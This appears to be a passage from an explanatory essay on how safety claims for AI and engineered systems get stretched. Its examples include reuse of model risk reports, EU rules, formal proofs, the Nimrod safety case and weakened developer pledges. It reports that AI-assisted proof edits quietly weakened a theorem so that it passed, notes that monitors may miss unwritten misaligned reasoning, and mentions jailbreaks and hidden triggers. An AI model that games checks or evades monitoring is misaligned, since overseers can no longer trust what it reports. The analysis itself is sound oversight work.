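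Anthropic applied the conditions to three models. After a lighter audit, it judged that Opus 4.1 was covered, because it had built the model in a way that should leave its behaviour largely the same. It judged that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were not covered, because both were better at recognising tests and Sonnet 4.5 also had additional abilities. Better test recognition was the only reason Anthropic gave for Haiku 4.5, so a comparison of general ability could have missed it.

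METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk is low for Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and any other model that meets the conditions. METR based its view of Opus 4.1 partly on information that Anthropic removed from the public version. Part of the argument that progress had been gradual relied on Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power went into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and METR could not directly verify these estimates. Outsiders can check the published conditions but have to trust the two organisations on some of the facts.

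When a safety claim about one model is applied to a newer one, the doubts about that claim still apply. METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory reason about misaligned aims by something like instinct, without writing anything down for monitors to catch. METR thought this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities. A lighter version of the same audit on Opus 4.1 would do little to resolve this doubt, which is about what that kind of audit can detect.

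Anthropic later reduced its reliance on such judgements. It committed to writing a sabotage report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid what it calls "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. Its February 2026 Risk Report also has separate alignment assessments for variants of its models, including a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. But the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 contains a new and very broad claim. According to METR (2026), Anthropic claims there that a model probably won't have coherent, dangerous aims of its own if the company trains it "in the near future" and by its "current standard practices". The claim carries over to any new model trained this way, so its scope depends on what counts as "standard practices" and how long "the near future" lasts.

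### European rules on changed systems

The EU AI Act treats changes to a finished system differently from changes to the general-purpose model underneath. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the provider of such a system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must assess it against the Act's requirements before selling it. A "substantial modification" then requires a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by planning changes in advance, provided the first assessment examined them.

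A new purpose can also make someone else responsible. If an employer sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the chatbot becomes a high-risk system and the employer takes on the duties of a provider, including the assessment. The employer can't simply rely on the chatbot company's tests, which covered ordinary conversation. The chatbot company has to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

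Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a model that its developer trains further is still the same model. A company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. That is far looser than Anthropic's threshold of 5% of fine-tuning compute, but the Commission is deciding who has legal duties, while Anthropic is deciding when evidence still holds. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so the Commission's figure should not be read as a safety margin.

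A voluntary code sets out how developers of the most capable models can reuse evidence. In its July 2025 text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, let a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The comparison applies to one kind of risk at a time, so a model could qualify for biological weapons and fail to qualify for cyberattacks. The developer must meet three conditions:

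- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

The third condition covers behaviour and safeguards as well as ability, which corrects the main fault in arguing that a safety claim about one model also holds for a less capable one. But it covers only known differences between the models, and a developer that has barely tested the new model's behaviour will know of few. The Code does require a wide safety margin to allow for uncertainty.

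The Code also seems to prevent the long chains found among medical devices. A reference model must have completed the full risk assessment itself, so a model that used the shortcut cannot serve as a reference. Ten successive models could each be slightly riskier than the reference, but all ten would have to stay close to that same reference. The exception is that models on the market before July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment, much as devices from before 1976 could serve as predicates. The developer must still know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

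*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the code, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on the other two, it has very little left to do for them. This is sensible for risks that grow with ability, and it lets the company spend more effort on the strongest model. The approach is harder to justify for behaviour, because Anthropic found Haiku 4.5 too different from an older Opus to share its report.

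According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a model that qualifies is exempt from independent outside evaluation, and its developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report. Outsiders may therefore have little chance to notice a wrong comparison. If the reference model later loses its status, for example because new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The Code doesn't automatically require the developer to withdraw the newer model in the meantime, so people could keep using it for months after the evidence for its safety stopped being valid.

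## Formal proofs and the assumptions they rest on

A formal proof can cover every request a system might receive, which no amount of testing can do. Engineers write a mathematical model of the system and a specification, an exact statement of what the system must do. They then prove that the model meets the specification under a list of assumptions, usually with a computer program checking each step.

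Suppose the server in the earlier example rejects any refund above £500 that a shop's AI assistant requests. An engineer could prove that the server never approves a larger refund, which no amount of testing could establish. But the proof assumes that the hardware works and that every refund goes through this server. It also covers only what the engineer specified, so if the limit applies to single refunds, the assistant can still give one customer ten refunds of £400.

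If the shop then announces that its refund system is "formally verified", it leaves out both the specification and the assumptions. A reader may conclude that no customer can wrongly get more than £500, which nobody has proved.

### A theorem that changed under its name

Sometimes the claim stays the same and the proof behind it gets weaker. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, found this in their own work on a system with two water tanks. A pump feeds the upper tank, which drains into the lower one, and a controller takes readings at regular intervals and adjusts the pump. They wanted to prove four things:

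- Neither tank overflows.
- After the target level changes, the system settles near it within a set time.
- It stays there until the target changes again.
- It performs acceptably for enough of the time.

They wrote the definitions and main theorems first, left ten proofs unfinished, and used ChatGPT to suggest ways to complete them. Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, tested each suggestion. Isabelle rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, but at this stage nothing prevented an edit from also changing the definitions and theorems. The project grew from nine files to sixteen. Isabelle eventually accepted all of them, and none used the commands that let an author skip a proof.

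The researchers then compared the result with their original outline. Of 100 named definitions and statements, 16 had changed in substance. Some changes were improvements, such as filling in a definition the outline had left blank, but others weakened what the proofs established.

One was a change from < to ≤ in the safety limit. Originally, the water had to stay below the tank's capacity. After the change it could reach capacity, and the monitoring software would still report that the tank was safe. The old rule also left little margin, since it counted a level just under the rim as safe. But the change could still matter if the gauge can't read above "full". An overflowing tank would then read exactly full, and a monitor that uses ≤ would never raise the alarm.

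The change to the main theorem was worse. P stands for the conditions on the system's settings and operation, and O, S, T and A stand for the requirements of no overflow, settling, tracking and availability. The symbol ∧ means "and", and → means "implies".

Intended: P → (O ∧ S ∧ T ∧ A)

After the edits: (P ∧ S ∧ T ∧ A) → (O ∧ S ∧ T ∧ A)

Any statement implies itself, so the S, T and A on the right of the second line follow from the S, T and A on the left, leaving only O to prove. Isabelle was therefore correct to accept the proof. But suppose the controller is so poor that the water never settles. The intended theorem would then be false, but the edited theorem would still be true because it applies only to cases in which the water does settle. Proving it therefore doesn't show whether the controller meets three of its four requirements.

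The theorem was still called "double_tank_end_to_end_assurance", which could mislead readers into thinking the researchers had proved all four. The claim stayed the same while its evidence shrank, unlike in ordinary guarantee inflation, so comparing earlier and later wordings would not have revealed the problem. ChatGPT wasn't solely responsible, since a person chose which version to build on at each stage.

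### Repairing the proof

Woodcock and colleagues went back to the original nine files and used the larger version as a source of ideas. They controlled the work with a tool called CAPRI, which accepts an edit only if Isabelle accepts the proofs and the edit stays within a written "contract". A typical contract allowed changes to the text of one proof, but not to the theorem, its assumptions, the definitions or any other file. If nobody could complete the proof within those limits, a developer had to approve a wider contract that named the extra changes. When the researchers tested CAPRI by replacing a theorem with a trivial one, Isabelle accepted the change but CAPRI rejected it.

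By 31 July 2026 the researchers had completed all ten proofs. The main theorem no longer assumes three of the four requirements, but derives all four from conditions on the system's trace, which is the record of how its state changes over time. The researchers have not yet proved that the modelled pump, tanks and controller always produce traces that meet these conditions. Since the conditions include clauses about strict safety and uniform tracking, much of the difficulty may lie in this missing step. The gap is now easy to find because the researchers list it as DT-R011, and they say that end-to-end verification is incomplete until the gap is closed.

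The study covers one small system, and only people on the same team have repeated the work. CAPRI also can't check whether a new definition that a contract permits describes the tanks well. The study is better evidence that a proof can drift in this way than that CAPRI is the best way to stop it.

### Proofs that held while the system failed

Users may also rely on a property that nobody tried to prove. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven found a serious weakness in the handshake of WPA2, the protocol that protected modern Wi-Fi networks. During the handshake, a device and a network agree on an encryption key. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, asked how the attack had gone unnoticed when researchers had formally proved the handshake secure.

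The theorem was still true. It established that the key stays secret and that an attacker can't forge the handshake's messages, and the attack broke neither property. But the model left out the step where a device installs the key for use. An attacker could make a device reinstall the same key, which undermined the encryption of later traffic. The encryption method had its own security proof, but the flaw lay in how the handshake and the encryption worked together. Formal methods could deal with the problem once researchers later built a wider model that included key installation. The model reproduced the attacks without the security fixes, and the researchers could prove that it didn't with the fixes in place.

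Verified software can fail in similar ways. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several computers, and each came with proofs that a computer had checked. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs | An example |
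|---|---|---|
| "Shim layer", which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that a whole request would arrive at once, and crashed when only part of it did |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proof-finding program crashed, IronFleet's tools reported that the software had passed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's server still passed after the researchers disabled its protection against repeated requests |

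The tool bug could occur with IronFleet's own download, which included a proof-finding program that crashed because its libraries were incompatible. A developer could then have "verified" any program, even one that asserted something false, without seeing a warning. It is debatable whether the specification bug counts as a bug. IronFleet's developers confirmed that their specification didn't cover repeated requests, but said they had known this and didn't consider it part of the property they had set out to prove. An application builder who expected that protection could still have read "verified" as including it.

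In more than eight months of looking, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols, the hardest part to get right. Four comparable systems without proofs had 12 reported protocol bugs in a single year. Those systems were larger and had many more users to report faults, so the comparison isn't exact, but it does suggest that the proofs worked where they applied. Most of the 16 bugs the researchers did find were in a few hundred lines of code at the boundary of the verified part, and they built tests for this boundary that detect 13 of the 16.

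### The assumptions that seL4 publishes

The seL4 project does much more to help readers avoid this mistake. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. Its developers have proved that the code does what its specification describes, that data can't be changed without permission, and that secrets don't leak. They warn that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

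seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the kernel's proofs hold. The hardware must work as the model predicts, about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors must be correct, and the kernel must have started up properly, which leaves about 1,200 lines of start-up code outside the proof. Attached devices also must not write directly to the kernel's memory when they shouldn't. Anyone who builds a product on seL4 can check each of these conditions. For example, if the product contains a network card with direct access to memory, the card's driver needs its own verification.

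The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can travel. The developers write, "We know this not to be the case." A program might get information about a secret from how long an operation takes, and the proof doesn't cover timing. The theorem is still valid for the channels in the model, but a sales page that promised "mathematically proven confidentiality" would hide this exception.

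seL4's developers note that some properties hold only on certain processors and in certain configurations, so a buyer needs to check which version the product uses. The list of assumptions may also be incomplete. The developers acknowledge that, for the part of the proof about how the kernel itself uses memory, readers have to trust them to have identified all the necessary conditions. Even so, checking a short list is far easier than checking thousands of lines of code. An ordinary test report could include a similar list.

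### Certified robustness

Researchers also prove things about neural networks, although usually about much narrower properties. The best-known kind of result is certified robustness, which shows that small changes to an input can't change a network's answer. For a classifier f and an input x, a certificate with radius r means that

f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Here x′ is the altered input and ‖x′ − x‖ is its distance from the original. The certificate covers every altered input within that distance, including those no attacker has thought of, which is an advantage over testing. But it provides no information about inputs further away, and the developer has to choose how to measure distance.

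A common measure of the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose these run from 0 to 1 and the certified radius is 1. Raising every number by 0.01 makes the image slightly brighter, which most people wouldn't notice. The distance is 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9, so the brighter image is well outside the certified radius. The network may still classify it correctly, but somebody would have to show that separately.

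A certificate can also apply to a wrong answer. If a network mistakes a particular stop sign for a speed-limit sign, a certificate for that image proves only that the network will keep making the mistake when the image changes slightly. Each certificate also covers only one input, so a developer who reports that 70% of the test images have a certified radius of at least 1 hasn't certified the next photograph a car's camera takes.

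With language models, it's harder to define a distance between prompts that reflects the changes attackers make. A proof that a model still refuses a request after someone swaps any two words would not cover the same request rewritten as a scene from a novel. Calling such a model "certified robust" without naming the permitted changes would claim more than the proof shows.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

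Some researchers want guarantees that cover an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

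Proponents of formal proofs argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in very capable systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger in a model, and it would be extremely hard to find by testing. Proponents also cite the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but failures fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better.

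Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and critics have focused on this requirement. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers who model physical objects get estimates instead of guarantees. On this view, the example of bridges supports better models more strongly than it supports proofs.

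One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal tools to check the lander's software for internal faults, but these checks couldn't guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Eliminating the software risk would reduce a 50% chance of failure to about 40%.

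Biology is even harder. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that nobody will soon prove that a new virus is harmless to people. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that such proofs would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

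These examples don't rule out every version of the idea. One reader of Dickson's essay objected that the idea's supporters had proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Proving this would require a model of the machine and a list of forbidden sequences, but not a simulation of the human body. The guarantee would be useful, but it wouldn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, so it would be wrong to call the machine "provably safe".

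### Whether an approximate model is enough

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees concern a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that an incomplete model can still support a guarantee, as long as everything it predicts is true. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is correct, a proof can rely on it even if the exact temperature and starting conditions are unknown.

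A model cautious enough to be reliably correct may have to allow for so many possibilities that the verifier can't prove anything useful. If a model of a room allows any temperature up to 1,000 degrees, it will almost certainly be correct, but nobody could use it to show that the room stays below 50. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would build such a model of human psychology, for an AI that might manipulate people. "A person may do anything" is certainly true, but a verifier that relied on it could approve almost no conversations. Whether a model can be both cautious enough to trust and precise enough to be useful probably varies a great deal from one use to another.

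As a second defence, Ammann proposes software that watches the system as it runs and switches to a simpler backup when events depart from the model. This would help if the software detected the departure early enough and the backup could still recover. It would therefore work better for a machine that overheats slowly than for a chatbot that has already told someone how to make a weapon.

One of Ammann's examples is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation. Its designers approximated the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most people. This is good evidence that a rough model can be useful. But Ammann notes that the model has no certified limit on its error, so it doesn't yet provide the kind of guarantee she wants.

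She claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will certainly work. Within a year of the 2024 paper, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was funding projects in the area, though one defender of the approach conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations yet. The approach's success depends largely on whether AI can help write the world models, which today takes a lot of skilled labour. In the 2026 double-tank study, researchers used AI for much simpler work and ended up with a valid proof of the wrong theorem. If an AI writes the world model too, it could make a proof easier by leaving out an awkward possibility, and a verifier that checks only the proof would accept the result.

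## Deadlines, competition and thresholds rewritten

Unlike a program that checks proofs, which applies the same rules however late a project is running, people who review a safety case may approve unfinished work if they are short of time or already sure that the system is safe. A company under pressure can also lower the standard until its existing evidence meets it. In both cases, the company can announce that the system has passed.

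### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling, and that a hot-air duct had ignited it. Designers had created this danger in stages, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

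The Ministry of Defence had already paid for the Nimrod safety case, which should have found the danger. The work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the ministry carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence company, was the independent adviser.

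Haddon-Cave's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says these people widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it sounded, because the aircraft lacked one of the hot-air ducts involved for about the first ten years and the permanent refuelling system for about the first twenty. By the late 1990s, the fleet was also ageing and the RAF was using it more heavily.

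When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. For many of the open hazards, BAE had recommended only further work. Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave its customers the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained, which goes beyond drift. But the ministry's team and QinetiQ could have found the gaps by reading the reports. The team did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave recalled in his 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

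The ministry's team then had to classify the outstanding hazards itself. It rated H73 "Tolerable" without a proper assessment, on what Haddon-Cave called an inadequate and unrealistic basis.

The finished parts of the safety case were unreliable too. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, lists errors that include these:

| Subject | According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
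|---|---|---|
| Fire protection where the fire later started | a detection and suppression system | neither existed there |
| Use of the hot-air duct | only while starting the engines | routinely throughout the flight |
| Insulation on the ducts | kept the surface cooler than the air inside | had gaps, and was missing or in poor condition in places |
| Leaks from fuel couplings | one in a million flying hours | about one a fortnight across the fleet by 2006 |

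People who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected most of these errors, but few at the Nimrod's base knew the safety case existed. The false entry about fire protection may have done particular harm, because a reviewer who believed it would have had less reason to worry about a fire in that part of the aircraft.

How far pressure caused all this is partly a matter of judgement. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had rushed the work and cut corners. Since 1998 the ministry had also been reorganising and trying to cut the output costs of its logistics organisation by 20% in five years. In *XV230 Chapter 13* of the Review, he writes that safety and airworthiness "slipped off the top of the agenda". But complacency could have produced similar mistakes without any deadline, and because people assumed the aircraft was safe, the remaining work looked like a sensible place to save time. He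 thought a burst duct on another Nimrod in November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, should have been a "wake up call".

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret unclear evidence as support. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents, thinks safety cases encourage it. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people who set out to prove a system is safe will focus on evidence that it is. They will nearly always succeed, because one can always find some evidence of safety, even for a dangerous system.

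Leveson's objection depends on her definition in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), which limits the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe. An engineer asked for such an argument has little reason to report that the system isn't safe. If the ministry had asked BAE to list the ways a Nimrod could catch fire, a report that didn't mention the refuelling overflow would have looked incomplete.

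Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint as Leveson when he called military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies", and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes the similarity. But the two drew different conclusions. Leveson's slides present Haddon-Cave's Nimrod inquiry as having blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases. He blamed it primarily on how the Nimrod safety case was prepared, and found that a competent one would have prevented the accident. He recommended that the ministry keep safety cases, write them in-house and rename them "Risk Cases". In his 2017 speech he called them "invaluable".

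Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that confirmation bias is a real danger. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that some criticisms of safety cases rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write them at the end of development, but they consider the criticism about confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*. According to research reported there, producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

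Peter Wilkinson, who worked on Britain's offshore safety regime after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that someone else has to challenge the case. He says British and Australian regulators emphasize rigorous challenge so heavily precisely because of confirmation bias. He also thinks Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod case, which he calls a seriously flawed model.

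The Nimrod case does count against a weaker version of this reply, in which having a reviewer is enough. QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser but did not read the reports. Even a diligent regulator may have trouble if it sees only material the company chose. In a 2014 email discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as saying that a safety case can draw the regulator into its presenters' way of thinking (*NYTimes*, 2014).

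In the same discussion in *NYTimes*, Leveson (2014) preferred requiring specific safety work, arguing that following a required process isn't subject to confirmation bias because the company doesn't choose what to show the regulator. This is true of some tasks, such as running a prescribed test and reporting every result. It is less convincing for tasks that involve judgement. For example, a team required to classify every hazard can still classify a fatal one as tolerable.

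Peter Ladkin, another participant, asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the bias if it is such a big problem. In another message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a participant who had worked closely with six to a dozen safety assessors saw no systematic bias under safety cases, and no difference from assessments in civil aviation. This testimony is useful, but people find it hard to see this kind of bias in colleagues whose judgement they respect.

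Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that few rigorous studies have tested whether safety cases work. Major accidents are rare, and the effect of safety cases is hard to separate from that of everything else that changed at the same time. He cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that offshore safety cases had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations so systematically before. But the review concerned perceived benefits, and people who have spent years on a safety case may well overestimate how much it helped them.

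### Safety work that cannot reveal danger

Without anyone ignoring evidence, a safety activity can make the people who carry it out more confident even though it had little or no power to reveal a problem. Drew Rae and Rob Alexander call this "probative blindness" in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance About Safety* (2017).

Suppose, for example, that an engineer assesses the Nimrod's ducts from the original drawings, which show insulation everywhere. He could be careful and open-minded and still never learn that some of it has since worn away. His report would look the same for a well-maintained aircraft and a dangerous one, so it shouldn't make anyone less suspicious of a fault. But its signature and hundred pages of detail will reassure most readers.

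This needs a different fix from confirmation bias. A sceptical reviewer can help when a report contains warnings that its authors played down. If the work could not have produced a warning, the reviewer may read every page and find nothing wrong, so somebody has to inspect the aircraft itself.

Pressure probably makes such work more common, because writing documents is quicker than carrying out inspections. The UK government's manual warns of the "apologetic" safety case, in which a team makes the best argument it can from the evidence it already has. It attributes this partly to limited resources, and says the danger is greatest when people start the safety case late or write it for a system already in use. A language model a few weeks from release is in a similar position. If the evidence doesn't support the planned claim, the developer can delay the release to collect more, make a weaker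 claim or change the requirements the model has to meet.

### Three changes to AI developers' rules

AI developers set most of their safety thresholds themselves, in policies they can revise, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The table summarizes three changes to these policies.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard (May 2025) | Protection against theft of the model had to cover Anthropic's own employees as well as many outside attackers | Sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, are outside the standard |
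| Anthropic's pause commitment (February 2026) | Anthropic would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards | Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor |
| OpenAI's safeguard requirements (April 2025) | No provision for what rivals release | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

ASL-3 is the level of protection Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4. Its security part concerns the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic changed the standard on 14 May 2025 and released Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May.

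Suppose a company has good evidence that outside criminals couldn't steal its model, but little evidence about its own engineers. That evidence would be incomplete under the earlier wording but could be enough under the later one, though the model is no harder to steal. The revision came eight days before the release, so it is reasonable to ask whether Anthropic would have met the earlier standard, but the timing doesn't show that it would have failed. One argument for the narrower standard is that some employees need access to the weights to do their jobs, and stopping every one of them from misusing it is much harder than keeping strangers out.

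Anthropic changed the pause commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, a comprehensive rewrite built around risk reports like the one METR reviewed. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Weakening the commitment doesn't alter any test result, but it alters what the company has promised to do after a bad one. The earlier rule was meant to stop development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic now also has to consider how far ahead of its competitors it is, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is.

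OpenAI attached conditions to its provision. Before adjusting a requirement, it would confirm that the risks had changed and assess whether the adjustment would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. The two Anthropic changes lowered requirements, whereas this provision only gives notice that OpenAI might lower one later.

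### The AI Safety Index

In July 2026 the advocacy group Future of Life Institute reported in its *AI Safety Index* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached specified danger limits. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

The Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the grades and kept each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

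This method matters more for the grades than for the finding about pledges. Anyone can compare two versions of a company's policy to check whether it weakened a pledge. Whether the change undermined safety frameworks generally is a matter of opinion, and the answer could depend on which experts were chosen. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers are known for similar concerns.

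The four companies accused of changing their safety thresholds also received the four highest grades for their safety frameworks, from B- for Anthropic down to C- for Meta. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no full framework, and none of them scored above D-. If critics punished only changed thresholds and broken pledges, a company could avoid criticism by never committing to anything. The Index avoids this problem by also marking down companies that have no framework.

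Critics can overstate their evidence too. On the Index's web page, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the reviewers, says that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The finding about pledges shows only that companies that no longer promise to pause have left themselves free to release an unsafe system. This is a good reason for concern, but it doesn't show that they plan to release one.

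### Competition as a reason

The companies' main reason for the conditions is competition. If a careful developer stops and the others continue, the most capable models will come from less careful developers, and the world may be no safer. According to the Index, Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they supported having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. Each made this conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The Index adds that they didn't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

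The argument from competition is serious, but it supports the claim that a release adds little risk, not that the model is safe. Suppose the yearly chance of some terrorist attack is 1%, and a rival's unprotected model raises it to 5%. A second unprotected model might raise it only to 5.5%, because attackers can already use the first. The second company could truthfully say that its release added half a percentage point. Without the rival's model, the same release might have added four points. The rival's release doesn't make the company's model any less dangerous, and people now face a higher risk than before either release.

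The reasoning also becomes weaker when many companies use it. If ten companies each add half a point and treat the others' releases as given, they add five points together, though each describes its own contribution as small. A company that lowers its safeguards in response to a rival also has to be right about the rival's system, which it usually knows much less about than its own.

Competition can be a reason to release a model, and reasonable people disagree about how good a reason it is, but it isn't evidence that the model meets a safety standard. A developer that cites competition should say that it is accepting a risk because of what others have done, which is roughly what OpenAI's condition about public acknowledgement would require.

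### Open revisions and old labels

A developer that openly revises its standard has not inflated a claim. It may have good reason to revise, for instance if a threshold turned out to measure the wrong thing, and a standard that could never change would soon be useless. Critics may still think the new standard is too weak, but both sides can see that they disagree about how much safety to require.

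A claim becomes inflated when someone loosens a standard but keeps using its old name. Suppose the developer of the imagined assistant promised in January not to sell any version unless tests supported a failure rate below 0.1%. In March it runs 300 trials without a failure, which support only a limit of 1%. A week before the launch, it changes the limit to 1% and announces that version 3 "meets our safety standard". The announcement is true, but a customer who remembers the January promise will assume the limit is still 0.1%, ten times stricter than the one the tests support.

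The developer could have prevented this by writing: "Version 3 meets our revised limit of 1%. It has not been shown to meet the earlier limit of 0.1%." The customer might still be annoyed about the change and suspect that the developer chose the new limit to fit its result, but would know what the tests supported. Publishing the revision in a policy document isn't quite enough, because few people who read the announcement will also compare two versions of the policy.

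A statement that a model has "ASL-3" security also meant more in April 2025, when the standard covered Anthropic's own employees, than it did in June. Using the label for both dates without saying which version applies invites readers to assume that the protection is the same. The date also matters for arguments built on a developer's promises. If an insurer or regulator reasoned in 2025 that Anthropic's models were acceptable partly because the company would pause without adequate safeguards, that argument lost a premise in February 2026, even if the models had not changed.

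## Claims restated in summaries, press releases and marketing

Few customers compare two versions of a safety policy or read a whole system card. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 is 150 pages long, according to *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025). Most people rely on a shorter account, such as an executive summary, launch post, news story or sales page. Whoever writes it has to leave something out, and often cuts the qualifications first.

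Suppose a company tests a chatbot that answers questions about painkillers, and five people write up the result, each working from the version before.

| Where it appears | Wording | What the writer dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | In a two-week trial, the chatbot gave adults a wrong dose in 3 of 212 answers about four painkillers (1.4%, 95% confidence interval 0.3% to 4.1%) | |
| Abstract | The chatbot gave adults a wrong dose in 1.4% of answers about painkillers | the uncertainty, and which painkillers |
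| Press release | The chatbot gives adults the right dose almost 99% of the time | the past tense, and the type of medicine |
| News story | AI gets medicine doses 99% right | the adults, and which chatbot |
| Sales page | Safe dosing advice for the whole family | the number |

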